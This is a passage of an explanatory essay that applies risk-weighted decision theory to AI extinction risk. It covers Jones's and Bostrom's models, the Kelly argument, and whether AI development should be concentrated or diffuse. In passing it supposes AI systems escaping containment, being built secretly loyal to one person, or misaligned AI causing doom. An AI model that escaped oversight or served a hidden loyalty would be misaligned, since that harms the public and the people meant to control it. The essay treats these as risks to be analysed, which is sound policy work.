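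How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with a coefficient, often written γ. When consumption rises by 1%, the value of an extra dollar falls by about γ%. With γ = 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, and consumption must grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches 10. That takes 40 years of AI use, with a total extinction risk of about one in three. With γ = 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. With γ = 3, the total risk is only 2%.

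These results are very sensitive to the annual risk. If it is 2% instead of 1%, the first year's loss is worth 12% of consumption but the gain is still worth 10%, so society should not use the AI at all.

Jones's second model has a single chance of extinction, at the moment society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The largest acceptable risk is 1 minus the ratio of social welfare without AI to social welfare with it, which is the formula above for k = 1. We can therefore add Ruth's risk function to his results. In each cell below, the first figure is his limit and the second is the limit after applying r(p) = p² to total welfare:

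| What successful AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% annual growth | 35%, 19% | 4.9%, 2.5% | 1.9%, 1.0% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93%, 74% | 7.1%, 3.6% | 2.6%, 1.3% |
| 10% annual growth and half the death rate | 57%, 35% | 29%, 16% | 26.5%, 14% |

With γ = 2, someone would refuse a 10% risk of extinction even for infinite consumption, because utility has a ceiling. A year of life has a utility of 6 at today's consumption and 7 at infinite consumption. Ordinary growth would already raise the average to 6.5, after discounting for time and mortality. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 6.5/7, or 7.1%.

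Jones calls γ a risk aversion coefficient, but he maximises expected utility throughout, so all the caution in his own results comes from diminishing marginal utility. The second figure in each cell also includes caution about utility itself.

How much risk people should accept depends on which kind of caution they have. Someone with γ near 1 and Ruth's risk function accepts a 19% risk in the first row, while someone with γ = 2 and no risk function accepts only 4.9%. If economists estimate γ from people's refusal to gamble with money, and part of that refusal comes from a convex risk function, their estimates will be too high. Adding a risk function to those estimates would then count the same caution twice.

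Longer lives raise the limit on acceptable extinction risk so much because they don't have the same diminishing returns as higher incomes. Jones writes that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". If AI only makes people richer, giving more weight to the future lowers the limit, because extinction then counts as a greater loss. If AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future can raise the limit above 90%, even with γ = 3.

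A simpler example shows why. If the number of births is fixed, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the number of people alive at any time. Someone who adds up welfare without discounting would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction for this. With Ruth's risk function, the limit is 29%. Both figures depend on the assumption that a population's value is proportional to its size.

Jones also points out that his models treat a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, which he says could justify lower limits on acceptable risk. REU offers one reason to treat the two differently. If total welfare is 100 and everyone has an equal share, Ruth values the certain loss of 10% of the population at 90, but a 10% chance of losing everyone at 81.

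Jones's later paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) considers reducing the risk as well as accepting or refusing it. Jones notes that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified, even if future generations are given no weight. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

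In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that the risks may arrive before the benefits. Growth speeds up only once AI can do nearly all the tasks that now hold production back, but an attacker needs to damage only one essential part of the economy, such as the financial system. An early AI system might therefore bring much of the risk and little of the benefit, so its acceptable risk would be lower than his earlier figures suggest.

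### Bostrom's argument for an early launch

Bostrom (2026) reaches a much higher limit in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considers only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. He argues that creating superintelligence is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die within decades without a medical breakthrough.

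In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would cut everyone's chance of dying in any year to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it at once therefore raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

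Ruth's risk function lowers these limits to 83% and 18%. So a quite risk-avoidant person can still accept a very high chance of extinction if she thinks a life of 1,400 years is 35 times as good as one of 40 years.

Bostrom doubts that most people value extra years this way. Few would accept a coin-flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He therefore also uses a utility function with diminishing returns, in which utility is proportional to life-years raised to the power 0.74, a value he takes from health economics research. This lowers the 97% limit to 93%, and adding Ruth's risk function lowers it further to 73%.

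His fuller models also discount future years at 3% and make each year after success twice as good. With his utility function, launching now is then better than never launching if the extinction risk is below 61%. Adding Ruth's risk function lowers that limit to 38%.

The launch can also be delayed, and most of Bostrom's paper is about how long to wait. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. Suppose safety work cuts the risk by 10% of its current level each year, with no discounting or diminishing returns. By Bostrom's formula, Daniel should launch once the risk has fallen to about 19%. If we replace expected utility with REU in the same model, Ruth should wait until it has fallen to about 10%.

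| Risk if launched today | Daniel's wait | Ruth's wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 6 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 15 years |

So even when Ruth would rather launch today than never, her caution can justify several extra years of safety work. Bostrom finds that long waits are best only when the initial risk is very high and safety improves at an intermediate rate. If safety improves quickly, the work is soon done, and waiting achieves little if it improves very slowly.

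He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system. He suggests moving quickly towards that point and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment. But he warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military programmes, or become permanent. Houlden (2024) also adds pauses to Jones's model, in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*. The code was corrected in 2025, and the new results show that some pause is optimal in cases where the original results did not.

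### Objections to counting only people now alive

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's approach leaves out most of what people care about. Häggström cares about future generations, and he expects most people would be appalled by the idea of risking everyone's death to live to 1,000. He also criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they create superintelligence. He notes that in some of Bostrom's cases, the advice is to launch immediately even if the risk is 95%.

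Giving future people some weight changes the limit a great deal. Suppose we add a number of further years of civilisation at its present size, which extinction would destroy and which would be equally good with or without AI:

| Further years of civilisation counted | Daniel's limit | Ruth's limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 6.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.3% | 0.7% |

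The limits would be higher if AI also improved the lives of future people. Still, the choice of whose lives to count affects the limits far more than Ruth's risk function does.

Bostrom says in the paper that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He has since told critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, though it may be one component of a more complex view. He also argues that concern for relatives can favor either a later or an earlier launch, since grandparents may want a later one for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. But this argument covers only people who already exist. Häggström anticipates the point about policy and thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, when decision-makers may act on it.

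Other critics have pointed out that AI could leave people alive in conditions worse than death. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a lasting tyranny in which people live for 1,400 years, and each year is as bad as an ordinary year is good. Daniel's limit on extinction risk then falls from 97% to 87%, and Ruth's from 83% to 59%. The longer lives that make success so attractive in Bostrom's model also make this failure much worse.

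### When stopping is also dangerous

Whatever we think of his numbers, Bostrom is right that the alternative to AI is not perfectly safe. Our formula assumed that it was. Let y be the chance of extinction from other causes if people stop developing AI, and let x now be the total chance if they go ahead. For someone with r(p) = pᵏ, the limit on x becomes

1 − (1 − y)(u₀/u₁)^(1/k).

With Ruth and Daniel's original utilities and y = 5%, Daniel's limit rises from 15% to 19%, and Ruth's rises from 7.8% to 12%. Ruth would then build the system at a 10% risk, as she would for any y above about 2.4%.

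As k gets larger, (u₀/u₁)^(1/k) approaches 1, so the limit approaches y. An extremely cautious person therefore chooses whichever option has the lower total chance of extinction, which means she accepts some risk from AI if stopping is riskier.

Risk aversion can even favour building AI. Suppose stopping leaves a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of a world with utility 100. Building AI would halve the chance of extinction but reduce the surviving world's utility to 92. Daniel values stopping at 90 and building at 87.4, so he stops. Ruth values stopping at 81 and building at 83, so she builds.

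Which option is safer also depends on what we count as a disaster. For someone who cares only about her own survival, a fatal heart attack next year is as bad as human extinction next year, and stopping AI leaves her at risk of a heart attack. For someone who cares about the survival of humanity, ordinary deaths are a different kind of loss from extinction because other people live on. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites are a strong reason to develop life-saving technology on either view, but they make stopping AI risky for humanity only if they threaten its survival.

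### The Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe she would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 0.02.

This is a limit on x, not an estimate of it. Aaronson explained the following month, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, that some readers had confused the two. He then gave a separate estimate that happened to be about the same, a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction.

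His limit is much lower than most of those in Jones's and Bostrom's models, but it applies to a different benefit. Knowing whether there is a deeper theory of physics may be wonderful and still be worth less than another thousand years of life. So his answer doesn't show that he is more cautious than someone who would accept a 20% risk for a cure for ageing.

Aaronson also put the chance that AI would play a central part in saving humanity at 2% or perhaps higher, and he favoured going ahead with extreme caution. If "saving humanity" means preventing an extinction that would otherwise have happened, AI does not raise the total chance of extinction on his estimates, so even a very risk-avoidant person could agree with him.

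### The Kelly argument

An argument from gambling seems to support a stricter limit. The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956, gives the share of her money a gambler should stake when she can bet repeatedly at favourable odds. The blogger Scott Alexander applied it to civilisation in a 2023 post, *Kelly Bets on Civilization*.

Suppose each bet has an 80% chance of doubling the stake and a 20% chance of losing it. Staking everything each time gives the highest average winnings, but the gambler has an 11% chance of having any money left after ten bets. Under the Kelly criterion, she stakes 60% of her money each time. If she wins eight of the ten bets, the expected number, she ends up with about 6.9 times her original money. She never stakes everything, however good the odds. A technology that could cause extinction seems to stake everything, so on this argument civilisation should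 refuse it.

This is an argument for logarithmic utility, not for REU. The Kelly stake is the one that maximises the expected logarithm of the gambler's money. A risk function alone does not reproduce it:

| Utility of money | Risk function | Share staked |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to money | r(p) = p | 100% |
| Proportional to money | r(p) = p² | 100% |
| Logarithm of money | r(p) = p | 60% |
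| Logarithm of money | r(p) = p² | 28% |

In the second row, each dollar staked is worth 0.64 × 2 = 1.28 dollars to the gambler, so she stakes all her money. If the chance of winning fell below about 71%, she would stake nothing. Her risk function affects how high the chance of winning must be for her to bet, but it never leads her to stake only part of her money.

Even for logarithmic utility, the argument has implausible implications when applied to extinction. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if extinction is like having no money, a person should refuse any chance of it for any finite prize. She also could not compare two options that both carry some chance of extinction, and probably every real option does. Jones uses a logarithm too, but he gives death a utility of zero and uses the logarithm only to measure how well the survivors live. With the same curve, a one-in-three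 chance of extinction then becomes acceptable. The acceptable risk therefore depends on how bad extinction is compared with survival, which the Kelly criterion cannot determine.

Kelly's reasoning also depends on a long series of bets. It is a good reason to worry about repeatedly accepting extinction risks, but it is much less useful for deciding how large a risk to accept once, if success would make later risks smaller.

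### Disagreement about odds and disagreement about risk

If Daniel, who maximises expected utility, raises his estimate of the chance of extinction to 19% while Ruth's stays at 10%, they will both give success a weight of 0.81 and value building equally. They will then make the same decision whatever the values of u₀ and u₁, as long as stopping is safe and development can only end in success or extinction.

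Someone with the risk function r(p) = pᵏ who faces an extinction chance of x makes the same decisions as a risk-neutral person who faces a chance of 1 − (1 − x)ᵏ. Ruth treats a 1% risk like one of about 2%, a 5% risk like one of 9.75%, and a 20% risk like one of 36%.

An observer who watched Ruth and Daniel make many such choices, with different values of u₀ and u₁, could infer at most that each gives success a weight of 0.81. That weight could come from believing that success has an 81% chance, or from believing that it has a 90% chance and squaring that probability. Whether someone chooses to build is therefore not good evidence of how likely they think success is. If we don't know their utilities either, we can infer even less from their choices.

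Asking people for their probabilities helps, if they answer carefully and honestly. Other choices can also tell the two explanations apart.

One method reverses which outcome is best. Suppose engineers will run a safety test, and Ruth thinks the system has a 10% chance of failing it while Daniel thinks the chance is 19%. Each can receive a prize worth 100 units of utility, or nothing:

| Bet | Daniel (19%, r(p) = p) | Ruth (10%, r(p) = p²) |
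|---|---|---|
| Prize if the system passes | 81 | 81 |
| Prize if the system fails | 19 | 1 |

We can't tell Daniel and Ruth apart from the first bet, but we easily can from the second. Daniel gives failure the same weight whether it is good or bad for him. Ruth gives it a weight of 0.19 when it is the worse outcome and 0.01 when it is the better one.

Ambiguity aversion could produce a similar pattern, because it may lead a person to undervalue both bets. To check for this, we can repeat the bets with a draw from 100 tickets, 10 of them marked. A person averse only to ambiguity will value the new bets at 90 and 10, while Ruth will still value them at 81 and 1.

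We can also find out how likely a person thinks failure is without knowing her risk function. We let her choose between winning a prize if the system fails and winning the same prize if she draws a marked ticket from a set of 100. Because the prizes are the same, she should choose the bet she thinks more likely to win, as long as her risk function always rises. Ruth should therefore prefer the tickets once more than 10 are marked, and Daniel once more than 19 are. An ambiguity-averse person may switch to the tickets too early, so we should also repeat the choice with a bet on the system passing. If her two switching points add up to much less than 100, we cannot infer a single probability from them.

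Ruth and Daniel would also differ on more detailed choices about AI. If the much better world is an even chance of utilities of 80 and 120, Ruth's value for building drops to 72.9, as calculated earlier, while Daniel's stays at 81 with his new estimate.

None of these bets works for extinction itself. Nobody could collect a prize for extinction, and anyone alive to collect a prize for survival would be certain to win it. The bets have to be about events that people would live through, such as a system failing a test or escaping from a contained environment. Even if Ruth and Daniel's bets showed that they gave such an event the same probability, the two could still disagree about how likely it was to lead to extinction.

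## Concentrated and diffuse AI development under risk-weighting

The limits calculated so far show whether someone like Ruth should accept a given chance of extinction. But that chance depends partly on who builds the AI. A single project may have time to be careful, but it may also end up with power over everyone else. If many projects compete, it is harder for any of them to gain that much power, but one careless project might be enough to cause a disaster.

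### The two options

AI development is *concentrated* when one project or a very few build the most capable AI, and *diffuse* when many independent projects do. Most real arrangements fall between the two, including the present one, in which a handful of companies lead.

The number of projects is also different from the number of AI systems or people that end up with power. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes a scale from a single dominant AI, through a few competing in a fairly stable balance, to almost countless AIs. A single project could spread access widely by licensing its models to hundreds of companies, and one of many projects could pull so far ahead that the others stopped mattering.

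Regulation alone does not concentrate AI development. If every large training run needed government approval, several companies could still build the most capable systems and check each other's work.

### Forethought's comparison

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the most detailed comparison. It examines three effects of having a single Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

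The first is racing. A single project would have no Western rival to beat, so it could spend longer on safety. Forethought thinks this benefit may be modest, because regulation could also slow several companies down, and competition sometimes leads companies to examine each other's systems and publish safety research. A single project could either ease or worsen the race with China. Pooling Western computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause. But China might centralise too, and a project founded to beat China might find it politically hard to stop at the crucial moment.

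The second is security. A single project has fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them with, which makes it harder for others to steal its models and use them to build weapons. But it is also a more tempting target, and governments could instead help several companies defend themselves.

The third is power. With no competitors, a single project could keep its best systems to itself, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. The project would also work more closely with the government. Forethought argues that these conditions would raise the risk of a coup and a permanent dictatorship, partly because it would be easier to build AI systems that were secretly loyal to one person.

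Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether centralising AI development would be good or bad, but guesses that it would probably be bad because of the risks from concentrated power. That guess depends partly on how dangerous AI itself is. Forethought puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, below 10%. It says this is lower than many people's estimates and that it has not modelled the trade-off.

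### The case for fewer projects

Several recent economic models support the claim that competition makes AI more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, they put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more likely to cause doom when it arrives. Once the number of firms passes a threshold, they keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if it achieves AGI.

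Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, explains the incentive in two parts. A lab that speeds up gets all the benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the added danger. It also improves its own chance of winning the market at its rivals' expense. Both effects grow with the number of labs:

| Arrangement | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
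|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 15 months | 81% |
| Labs under a common rule on speed | 69 months | 6% |

Gan chose the settings to give three labs a 75% chance of catastrophe, so these levels are not estimates. The comparison between the rows is more useful. Going from three labs to two lowers the risk much less than making all three obey the same speed limit, which is a stronger argument for coordination than for closing companies down. In Gan's model, labs would slow to the coordinated pace even without a rule if each published its findings at once, because none could then get ahead. Gan notes that real publication falls short of this ideal and would also help foreign rivals.

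*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can each speed up or pause in response to the other. When the risk of a shared disaster is low, the only stable outcome is a race. When the risk is high enough, racing is no longer stable and the firms hold back out of self-interest. At levels in between, either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can gain a larger lead before its rival responds.

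Some supporters of a single project also argue that having more projects would be more dangerous even without racing. They compare building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains good and bad AIs, with more projects meaning more draws. If one bad AI could kill everyone before the good ones could stop it, people should draw as few balls as possible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar comparison for rival states. It suggests that officials who fear falling behind might accept a double-digit risk of losing control, and that if several powers did so, the result would be "global Russian roulette".

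### The case for more projects

The main argument for diffuse development is that concentrated development would give someone too much power. Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, worries about measures that reduce competition between AI providers or restrict advanced AI to a few people. He thinks it would be bad for AI or a small unelected group to control humanity, even if everyone were materially well off. He accepts some restrictions for safety, but wants them to address specific, measurable risks.

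Supporters of dispersed power also argue that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, whereas the fear of runaway AI rests mostly on theory. In societies where many people have roughly similar power, each person also faces pressure to behave well, and someone who controls a uniquely powerful AI might escape that pressure.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how, if AI systems improved themselves quickly enough, the first project to build AGI might gain enough of an advantage to become the world's government in practice. Forethought argues that this possibility strengthens the case for several democratic governments running the project together, since the others could resist if one became authoritarian.

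The same scenario weakens the case for diffusion. If one project could take over the world soon after reaching AGI, it might do so whether it started with no rivals or with ten. Starting with many projects protects people from tyranny only if several remain powerful.

### Applying the theory

No published work seems to apply REU, or economists' rank-dependent utility, to the choice between concentrated and diffuse development. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) discusses REU in connection with AI agents' own attitudes to risk. A reader's comment on *Longtermism risk and extinction*, Pettigrew's online version of his argument about hastening extinction, is a little more closely related to this choice. The reader points out that attitudes to risk affect how we should compare the possible outcomes of AGI, and therefore matter for AI strategy.

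The three cases below are a new application of the theory, and their numbers are invented for illustration. Daniel again maximises expected utility, and Ruth has the risk function r(p) = p².

### Case 1: the order of the worst outcomes

Suppose both options have a 90% chance of leading to a much better world, but differ in what is likely to go wrong:

| Option | Extinction | Lasting tyranny | Much better world |
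|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 3% | 7% | 90% |
| Diffuse | 8% | 2% | 90% |

Extinction has a utility of 0 and the much better world has a utility of 100. People might give the tyranny a utility of 20 if it would be dull and orderly, or −20 if it would be cruel enough to be worse than extinction.

| Utility of tyranny | Concentrated, for Daniel | Diffuse, for Daniel | Concentrated, for Ruth | Diffuse, for Ruth |
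|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91.4 | 90.4 | 83.6 | 81.7 |
| −20 | 88.6 | 89.6 | 78.3 | 80.2 |

Daniel and Ruth both prefer concentrated AI development when tyranny is better than extinction, and diffuse development when tyranny is worse. In either case, Daniel's preference is by a margin of 1.0 and Ruth's is by 1.9.

The options differ only in which catastrophe gets five percentage points of probability, and the two catastrophes differ in utility by 20. For Daniel, the options therefore differ in value by 0.05 × 20 = 1. With the utility of tyranny set at 20, Ruth compares a 97% chance of avoiding the worst outcome with a 92% chance. She gives these chances weights of 0.941 and 0.846, so for her the options differ in value by about 0.095 × 20 = 1.9.

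No attitude to risk could reverse either result. With tyranny at 20, concentration is more likely than diffusion to lead to something better than extinction and equally likely to lead to the much better world, so it stochastically dominates. Even a risk-inclined person with r(p) = √p prefers it, by about 0.5. If two people agree on these probabilities but disagree about the choice, they must disagree about whether tyranny is worse than extinction.

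Many people will not know what kind of tyranny to expect. Suppose its utility is equally likely to be 20 or −20. Daniel is then indifferent, because the average equals the utility of extinction. Ruth prefers diffusion, but only by about 0.05, because concentration makes the cruel tyranny more likely. On these numbers, the uncertainty gives her a very weak reason to avoid concentrated power. The reason would be much stronger if the cruel tyranny were far worse than extinction, but Daniel would then prefer diffusion too.

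### Case 2: attitude to risk alone

Now suppose that tyranny is not a possibility. Concentrated development is safer but less rewarding, perhaps because one project would be slower to innovate and would share its systems with fewer people:

| Option | Chance of extinction | Utility if people survive | Value for Daniel | Value for Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 5% | 80 | 76.0 | 72.2 |
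| Diffuse | 10% | 88 | 79.2 | 71.3 |

Here Daniel prefers diffusion and Ruth prefers concentration, although they agree on every probability and utility. For someone who raises probabilities to a fixed power, the preference changes at a power of about 1.76.

Ruth and Daniel disagree only if survival under concentrated development has a utility between about 79.0 and 83.4, a fairly narrow range in which Ruth prefers concentrated development and Daniel prefers diffusion. Above that range both would prefer concentrated development, and below it both would prefer diffusion.

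The calculation doesn't depend on which option is concentrated. If we swap the labels, diffuse development has the 5% risk and the utility of 80, and Ruth prefers it. The swapped version is plausible, because a single project that pooled everyone's computing power might produce greater benefits sooner but miss a mistake that several competitors would have caught. Ruth is cautious, so she prefers the safer option, but whether that is concentrated or diffuse development is an empirical question.

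Even a small chance of tyranny can reverse Ruth's preference. Suppose we return to the original labels and add a tyranny with a utility of −20 to the concentrated option, taking its probability from the chance of success. A 0.5% chance of tyranny is enough to make her prefer diffusion. To prefer concentration, she needs to be very confident that a single project would not become a tyranny, or the safety advantage has to be larger than in this example.

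One of Forethought's reasons for wanting several projects is that dictatorship would be a disaster. Another is that a more plural world is more likely to explore many kinds of future and find very good ones. The first reason resembles Buchak's existential insurance and the second is closer to her lottery ticket, so Ruth's caution strengthens the first and weakens the second. For example, suppose there is a 90% chance of a good future, with a utility of 100, and a 10% chance of a dictatorship no better than extinction. Cutting the chance of dictatorship to 9% is worth 1 unit to Daniel and 1.8 to Ruth. If pluralism instead made half of the good futures better by 10 units, that would be worth 4.5 to Daniel and only 2.0 to Ruth.

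### Case 3: hedging

Another common argument is that risk-averse people should diversify. Buchak defends a version of this argument for charitable giving.

Suppose a donor has $200 to divide between two charities. Each $100 does 2 units of good if the charity's approach works and 1 unit if it doesn't, and each approach has a 50% chance of working. Every way of dividing the money does 3 units of good on average, so Daniel is indifferent. If Ruth gives it all to one charity, she has an equal chance of doing 2 or 4 units, which she values at 2.5. If she splits the money equally and the charities succeed or fail independently, she has a 50% chance of doing 3 units and a 25% chance each of doing 2 or 4, which she values at about 2.63. If exactly one of the two approaches is certain to work, but she doesn't know which, splitting equally guarantees 3 units. If both approaches work or fail together,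 splitting gains her nothing.

Buchak adds that a risk-avoidant person may accept a slightly lower average to get this protection. She also notes that such a person might still give everything to one charity if it insured against a danger the world already faced, or if everyone else was funding the other.

This argument works because the two charities' results add up. If one fails, the other still does as much good as before. AI projects may not work like that. Suppose three independent projects each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and a future without one has a utility of 100. The total risk depends on how their failures combine:

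| Arrangement | Chance of losing everything | Value for Daniel | Value for Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project | 5% | 95.0 | 90.3 |
| Three projects, and any failure dooms everyone | 14.3% | 85.7 | 73.5 |
| Three projects, and each failure destroys a third of the future's value | About 0.01% | 95.0 | 90.7 |
| Three projects, and only three failures doom everyone | About 0.01% | 99.99 | 99.98 |

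In the second row, people survive only if all three projects avoid disaster, which has a probability of 0.95³, or about 85.7%. In the last row, disaster requires all three to fail, which has a probability of 0.05³.

Buchak's argument applies directly only to the third row, where three projects have the same average result as one but a smaller spread. Ruth prefers three projects by about 0.4, and Daniel is indifferent. In the second and fourth rows, the number of projects changes the probability of disaster. Daniel and Ruth have the same preference in each of these rows, so the case for or against more projects there doesn't depend on risk aversion.

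### Whether one failure is enough

The choice between the second and fourth rows depends largely on whether attack is easier than defence. Supporters of a single project point out that people are fragile, and that some technologies, such as engineered diseases, seem to help attackers more than defenders. If so, a safe AI built a few months before a dangerous one might not protect anyone.

People who favour having several AI projects reply that one responsible project could protect the rest. It might discover how to make advanced AI safe and share the method, or produce evidence of danger that convinced everyone to slow down. They can accept that one project might no longer be able to protect the rest once AI systems can design weapons that no defence could stop.

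Barak thinks the answer varies by threat. He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, partly because it would make fixing and updating software cheap. He is less sure about biological weapons. More generally, he suggests defenders could have the advantage if good actors controlled much more computing power than bad ones and used it wisely.

Someone who is unsure whether one failure would doom everyone or it would take all three can weight each possibility by how likely she thinks it is. With three independent projects that each have a 5% risk of failure, the total risk of disaster is above 5% if she gives the first possibility more than a 35% chance. Ruth and Daniel switch at exactly the same point, because the options differ only in how likely disaster is.

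Racing could also raise the risk that each project poses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster competitors. If competition raised each project's risk from 5% to 7%, the total risk from three projects would rise from 14.3% to 19.6% if one failure were enough to cause a catastrophe. If all three had to fail, the total would still be only about 0.03%, and each project's risk could rise to about 37% before three projects became more dangerous than one with a 5% risk. But this assumes the failures are independent, which is probably wrong.

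### Shared methods and correlated failures

Models from different companies may make the same mistakes if they are built in similar ways. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions with known answers. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Possible reasons include overlapping training data, similar methods of training on human feedback and the same basic design.

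*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) uses such correlations to calculate how many independent forecasters a group is equivalent to. Ten agents running on the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. By the same formula, three companies' models with the correlations above would be equivalent to about 1.1 or 1.2.

Software shows a similar pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes research by Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than if their failures had been independent. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as independence would have allowed. The paper also describes research finding that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable.

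These figures make it unsafe to assume that AI projects would fail independently, but we can't use them to estimate how often several projects would lose control together, because they measure wrong forecasts and faulty programs, not AI takeovers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that correlated failures matter especially for safety systems with several layers, because those systems rely on different parts failing under different conditions.

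We can add a shared flaw to the earlier example. Suppose each project still has a 5% risk, but two of those five percentage points come from a flaw that all three have in common:

| Source of each project's 5% risk | Total risk if one failure is enough | Total risk if all three must fail |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely separate | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| Partly a shared flaw | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Entirely a shared flaw | 5.0% | 5.0% |

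The shared flaw makes three projects about 160 times as dangerous if they were supposed to back each other up, so that a catastrophe requires all three to fail. But it makes them safer if one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, because the failures overlap instead of happening at different times.

Trying different methods therefore helps if one good project can protect everyone, but hurts if one bad project can kill everyone. Suppose exactly one of two approaches to AI safety works, and nobody knows which. In the first case, people should try both, since one is sure to succeed. In the second, trying both guarantees disaster, so it would be better to choose one and take the 50% risk. AI projects can therefore be very different from charities, since Buchak's donor gains the most from splitting her money when exactly one of two charities will work.

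Concentrated development is still exposed to shared flaws. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that standardising a whole government on one model, which may look cautious, exposes every part of it to that model's flaws. A single project could reduce this danger by building several different systems, and having many projects might not reduce it if they copy each other.

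### Two claims about risk aversion

People who favour a single project may say that risk aversion supports central control, and their opponents may say that it supports dispersed power. Each claim is true under some assumptions:

| | When risk aversion supports central control | When risk aversion supports dispersed power |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Tyranny is better than extinction | Tyranny is worse than extinction |
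| Case 2 | One project is safer, and several would bring greater benefits | Several projects are safer, and one would bring greater benefits |
| Case 3 | One failure is enough to doom everyone | One good project can protect everyone, or each project affects only part of the future |

The first row also assumes that concentration makes extinction less likely and tyranny more likely. If a single project provoked a more dangerous race with China, for instance, it might make both more likely, and then nobody should want it, whichever ranking they accept.

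"Supports" also means different things in different rows. In Case 2, risk aversion changes Ruth's decision. In Case 1 and most of Case 3, it only strengthens her preference for an option Daniel would also choose. In those cases, someone who says "I favour central control because I am risk-averse" has left out the main reason, which is a belief about tyranny or about how failures combine.

Real choices mix the cases. Suppose a single project has a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 5% chance of becoming a tyranny. With three independent projects, each has a 5% chance of causing extinction, any failure dooms everyone, and the overall chance of tyranny is 1%. Extinction and a much better world still have utilities of 0 and 100. Daniel prefers the single project unless the utility of tyranny is below about −132, and Ruth does unless it is below about −119. Either would therefore prefer three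 projects only if tyranny were further below extinction than extinction is below the much better world. If one good project could protect everyone instead, both would prefer three projects even if tyranny were only as bad as extinction.

Forethought argues that the difference between good and bad versions of each option matters more than the choice between them. We can see how this might be so by giving tyranny a utility of −20 and changing how well people govern each arrangement:

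| Arrangement | Extinction | Tyranny | Value for Daniel | Value for Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One project with weak checks | 5% | 5% | 89.0 | 79.1 |
| One project with strong checks | 5% | 2% | 92.6 | 85.7 |
| Three projects without a common safety rule | 14.3% | 1% | 84.5 | 71.4 |
| Three projects with a rule that halves each one's risk | 7.3% | 1% | 91.5 | 83.7 |

Ruth and Daniel rank the four arrangements in the same order. They prefer three well-regulated projects to one with weak checks, but would choose one project over three if all had weak checks.

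Forethought suggests some designs that could improve the options in this way. A single project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share its models with private companies that adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several competing projects could be required to get a central body's approval before training much more capable systems. If such a design makes both extinction and tyranny less likely without making the good outcomes worse, people can support it without first agreeing on how cautious to be.
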